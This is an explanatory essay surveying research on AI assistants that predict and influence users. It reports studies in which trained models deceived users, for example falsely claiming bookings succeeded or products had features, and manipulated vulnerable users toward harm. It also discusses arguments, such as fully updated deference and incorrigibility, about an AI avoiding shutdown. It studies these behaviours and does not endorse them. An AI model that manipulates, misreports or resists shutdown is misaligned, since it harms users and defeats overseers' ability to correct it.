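Suppose Ines reaches her client's office in Porto and walks two blocks past it, because she is going to a pharmacy that isn't on the assistant's list of destinations. Each extra block takes her further from both the office and her mother's flat. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the assistant gives each block a probability of 0.12 whichever destination she wants, so it remains almost certain that she is going to the office. Now suppose it also considers $\beta=0$, under which she is equally likely to walk either way,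 and that it thought the two values equally likely when she reached the office. The two blocks have a probability of $0.12^2=0.014$ under $\beta=1$ and $0.5^2=0.25$ under $\beta=0$. The assistant is then about 95% sure that its usual model doesn't fit, and shouldn't tell the client that she is about to arrive.

This method stops the assistant from acting on a bad guess, though it doesn't reveal where she is going. But it works only if the error causes a failed prediction. An assistant that wrongly thinks Ines loves lying in bed will predict every snooze correctly and become more confident in its model.

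### Are preferences the right target?

All of these remedies assume that Ines has a true preference about her mornings for the assistant to find. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on CLIPS, argues with colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) against treating preferences as the basic thing that AI should serve. Preferences change, people can want to harm others, and it is hard to infer what someone prefers from what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

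*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences on several levels and over different lengths of time, and partly form them through interaction, including with AI systems. In the evening Ines wants to run, but at six the next morning she wants to sleep. Over the year she may want to be healthier, or to stop feeling guilty about not running. An assistant that satisfies her preferences has to decide which of these count, and it can't tell from her behaviour alone.

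One practical answer is to hold the assistant to the standard of a good human secretary. If Ines asked a secretary to wake her at six, the secretary would ring at six. After two weeks of her snoozing, the secretary might ask whether she still wanted the call. The secretary could do both without knowing whether she was tempted, mistaken or happy to stay in bed.

A defender of preferences could reply that Ines's preferences include how she wants an assistant to treat her. If she wants it to follow what she decided the evening before, and that preference outweighs her wish for another hour's sleep, then waking her satisfies her preferences. The model by Evans and colleagues makes a similar distinction between what the figure values and what tempts it in the moment. People also have to agree on the standards for each role, and what they agree to will depend on their preferences.

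Standards also leave many decisions open. No general rule can determine how much an extra hour of sleep is worth to Ines when she needs a train, so the assistant has to ask her or infer it from her earlier choices. The standard is more useful for the alarm, because it works even if the assistant never learns why she snoozes.

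## Does predicting people give an assistant a reason to steer them?

An assistant can change what Ines does, and sometimes what she wants, through what it shows her, suggests to her or leaves out. If its score depends on her actions, it can raise that score by planning around what she is likely to do, or by making high-scoring actions more likely.

Such influence can be harmless. The assistant changed what Ines did by announcing that it would translate the contract, which saved them both time. Whether it has a reason to steer her against her interests depends on what earns it a good score.

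### Hiding the alternative

Suppose the assistant has picked a hotel in Porto and asks Ines to approve it. It can also show her a cheaper alternative, or hide it.

| | She accepts the proposal | Value to her | Her later rating, if hiding changes her tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the alternative | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Hide the alternative | 90% | 5 | 7 |

The value is an average that includes the times Ines turns the proposal down. Even if two assistants make the same predictions about her, one rewarded for acceptances will hide the alternative, while one rewarded for value to her will show it.

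Suppose hiding the alternative also changes her tastes. After a few stays in expensive hotels, she cares more about comfort, and she rates the result 7. An assistant rewarded for her later rating will hide the alternative, even though she would have objected at the start.

For this reason, PARE-Bench's acceptance rate would be a risky training target, though it is a reasonable measurement alongside the share of goals achieved. Laidlaw and colleagues warn about a related problem with rewarding an assistant only for its own actions. In their building game, such an assistant could increase its reward by placing the easy blocks before the person got to them.

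An assistant can learn to hide things without an explicit model of people, because training by trial and error reinforces showing people whatever they accepted. With a good model of the person, the assistant can do this more precisely, because it can tell who will respond to what.

### Steering that models learned in training

The closest experiment to the hotel example is about shopping. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise simulated customers, who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on the models. A customer got a value of 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

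When the customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but the value they got fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. One trained model told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution they wanted, when none of the three on offer did.

Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and collected the rating only after the customer had seen the outcome. Value now rose along with satisfaction. The chatbot could no longer gain by raising false hopes, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what it had said. An online study with real people also favoured this version. But a later rating corrects only false expectations. If hiding the cheaper hotel changes Ines's tastes, she will still rate her stay a 7.

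*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more harmful behaviour in models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip using a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling.

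In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to recognise these users from background details suggesting they were easily led, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

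These results show that ordinary training can produce steering that nobody asked for, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The models were also small and are now old.

### How far can an assistant move real people?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on AI. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average. That average includes conversations with no hidden aim, so it doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation.

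The researchers also tested whether four language models could predict each person's change from the conversation. The predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for always predicting no change, so the models were poor at predicting how far a particular person would move. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help. These models are old, and newer ones may predict better.

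An assistant can steer people without predicting what they will do next. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which assistants with hidden manipulative aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Giving the assistants explicit psychological tactics added little to the effect.

It is less clear whether the effects last. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to model how long such effects persist, and calls the behavioural effects of manipulation "poorly quantified". None of these experiments shows an assistant changing someone's lasting tastes to get better ratings, as in the hotel example, and the support for that possibility is mainly theoretical.

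### Whose preferences should count?

Ines's present tastes favor the honest display by 6 to 5, but her later tastes favor hiding by 7 to 6. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this kind of conflict using a model where the person's reward function can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the AI shows him one, it loses 100 points. But this turns him into a believer, so the AI gains 100 points each time it shows him another. If the AI adds up how Bob feels at each moment, converting him gives a higher total than not converting him from the third step onwards.

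Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change, and find a drawback in each.

| Objective | What it counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | How the person rates each moment at the time | Rewards changing them early so that later moments score well |
| Final reward | How they rate everything at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
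| Initial reward | How they would have rated everything at the start | Can hold them to wishes they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, but only for plans that leave their preferences on that path | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
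| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement ("ParetoUD") | Only plans at least as good as no AI by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

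Using Ines's initial preferences would solve the problem in the hotel example, but it can also lead an AI to change people for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably stop it from steering people. Planning further ahead gives influence more time to work, as with Bob, while planning less far ahead misses the later harm, as when a website uses clickbait that gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later.

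The last objective in the table is the most cautious, but it could still let the assistant hide the cheaper hotel. Suppose that without the assistant Ines would find a room she rates 4 by both her present and her later tastes, and that by her later tastes she would rate the honest display 6. Then the honest display and the one that hides the hotel are both better than no assistant by either set of tastes. Neither display is better than the other by both sets, so the rule permits either. The rule protects her from being worse off than she would be without the assistant, but it doesn't guarantee honesty.

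These invented cases show what could go wrong, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout, though, that the AI knows the person's possible preferences and how they would change, so better prediction wouldn't remove the conflict. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Removing the incentive to change someone

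Instead of deciding which tastes Ines should have, designers can try to ensure that the assistant gains nothing by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their method scores an action $a$ as if the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$:

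$$\text{score}(a)=U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

In the hotel example, the delicate part is Ines's tastes and the default is to show the alternative. The assistant therefore scores hiding the alternative by the tastes she would have had if it had been shown to her honestly. Hiding then scores 5 instead of 7, so the assistant shows her the alternative.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot running an errand before some ice cream melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short one 10, but a person is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in and takes the short route. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because it scores the short one as if the person were still in the way. This robot has no reason to move the person, but it still responds to where they are, and takes the short route if they have already fallen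 in for some other reason.

The method has several drawbacks. Designers have to accept lower scores, although the robot's drop from 10 points to 1 is intended here. They also need a causal diagram of what affects what, and a simulation or further assumptions, because experiments alone generally can't separate the effects over several steps. The assistant still has to predict the person, since it needs a forecast of how her tastes would develop under the default action.

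Designers must also decide what to mark as delicate. If they score the assistant on acceptances and mark only Ines's tastes as delicate, hiding the alternative still scores 90%, because it works through what she knows. They could mark her knowledge as delicate too, but then the assistant would get no credit for telling her about the later train she has never noticed, since that also works through what she knows.

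Finally, removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated article recommendations, in which users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

### Leaving the decision to the person

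An assistant has less reason to steer Ines's decision if it expects her decision to be better than its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when that is so. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what the action is worth to them.

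The train-ticket example has the same structure if asking takes no time. As before, acting without asking saves $40p-30$ minutes on average, where $p$ is the probability that Ines wants the exchange. If she always answers correctly, letting her decide saves $10p$ minutes on average.

| Probability that she wants it | Act | Let her decide | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
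| 0.90 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain from asking is never negative when the person is perfectly rational, so the assistant never does better by acting without asking. But the gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain of the answer, so even a small rate of human error can outweigh it. If Ines gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the assistant does better to act without asking once $p$ is above about 0.98.

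Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the gain when the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and $P(C)$ is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is uncertain and the person tends to choose what is good for them. It doesn't defer to a toddler alone in a self-driving car, because the goal is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

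How the assistant models people therefore matters. Suppose it has learned from a log that Ines approves nine proposals in ten, but it treats her answer as unrelated to whether the proposal is good for her. At $p=0.9$, asking her is worth $0.9\times6=5.4$ minutes and acting is worth 6, so it has no reason to ask. An assistant that can predict her answers but doesn't connect them to what she wants thus has less reason to leave decisions to her.

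Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because an assistant that is less confident than its evidence justifies will be less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, but only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Code run on the wrong version may simply fail, or it may crash the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the other.

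So even when the user is perfectly rational, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. They cite Emmons and colleagues (2024), who show that an assistance game can reward an assistant for interfering with what the user observes. Scoring by true value favours the honest display in the hotel example, but it doesn't guarantee honesty in every case.

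### When the assistant no longer needs to ask

If an assistant defers only because it is uncertain, it has no reason to defer once it has learned enough. This objection is called the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to research by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

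The essay *updated deference* argues that an AI unsure of people's goals might let them switch it off because they know something it doesn't. But it might do even better by staying on, watching them until it has learned all it can, and then acting on its own conclusions. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid the off switch now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, because in their game the robot can learn only from the person's decision.

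This would do little harm if the AI's final conclusions were right, but the objection matters because they may be wrong. An assistant that is certain Ines snoozes because she loves lying in bed expects to learn nothing from asking her, even if it is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which mistakes in the reward functions a system considers remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

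For present assistants, the argument is more a warning about overconfidence than a description of what they do. It matters in practice even without superintelligence. The safety of the rule that Ines's assistant should stop asking once $p$ is above 0.93 depends on how accurately the assistant estimates $p$.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) deals with a narrower problem, in which a robot's early guess leaves the person no way to correct it. A system is *corrigible* if people can correct it or shut it down. In the paper's example, a person and a robot each add one block to a structure. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

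The ordinary robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants A would then always place a block at the side, while someone who wants B would do so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability $b$ for A and the person places a block at the side, the probability rises to

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b=0.2$ this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and also built B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds, a person who wants A can't get it.

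The proposed robot assumes that the person knows it is watching and chooses a move that makes their goal clear. Only B has a block on top, so someone who wants B would start there, and a block at the side now means A. The robot works out the goal from one move, however sure it was of B beforehand. The paper proves that this approach gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off.

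This gives the person more control over the outcome, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The method assumes that the true goal is on the robot's list, and the paper tests it only on the block example. In the idealised version, the robot is certain of the goal after a single move, so if the person placed that block by mistake, the robot would treat the mistake as conclusive evidence of what they want.

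Another approach does not rely on the assistant's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility across a broad class of problems in which an agent can be shut down or can tamper with its reward. It proposes separate safety rewards that rank above the task reward, so the agent considers the task only after meeting the safety requirements. Similarly, Ines's assistant could have a rule that it must ask before spending her money, however sure it is that she will say yes.
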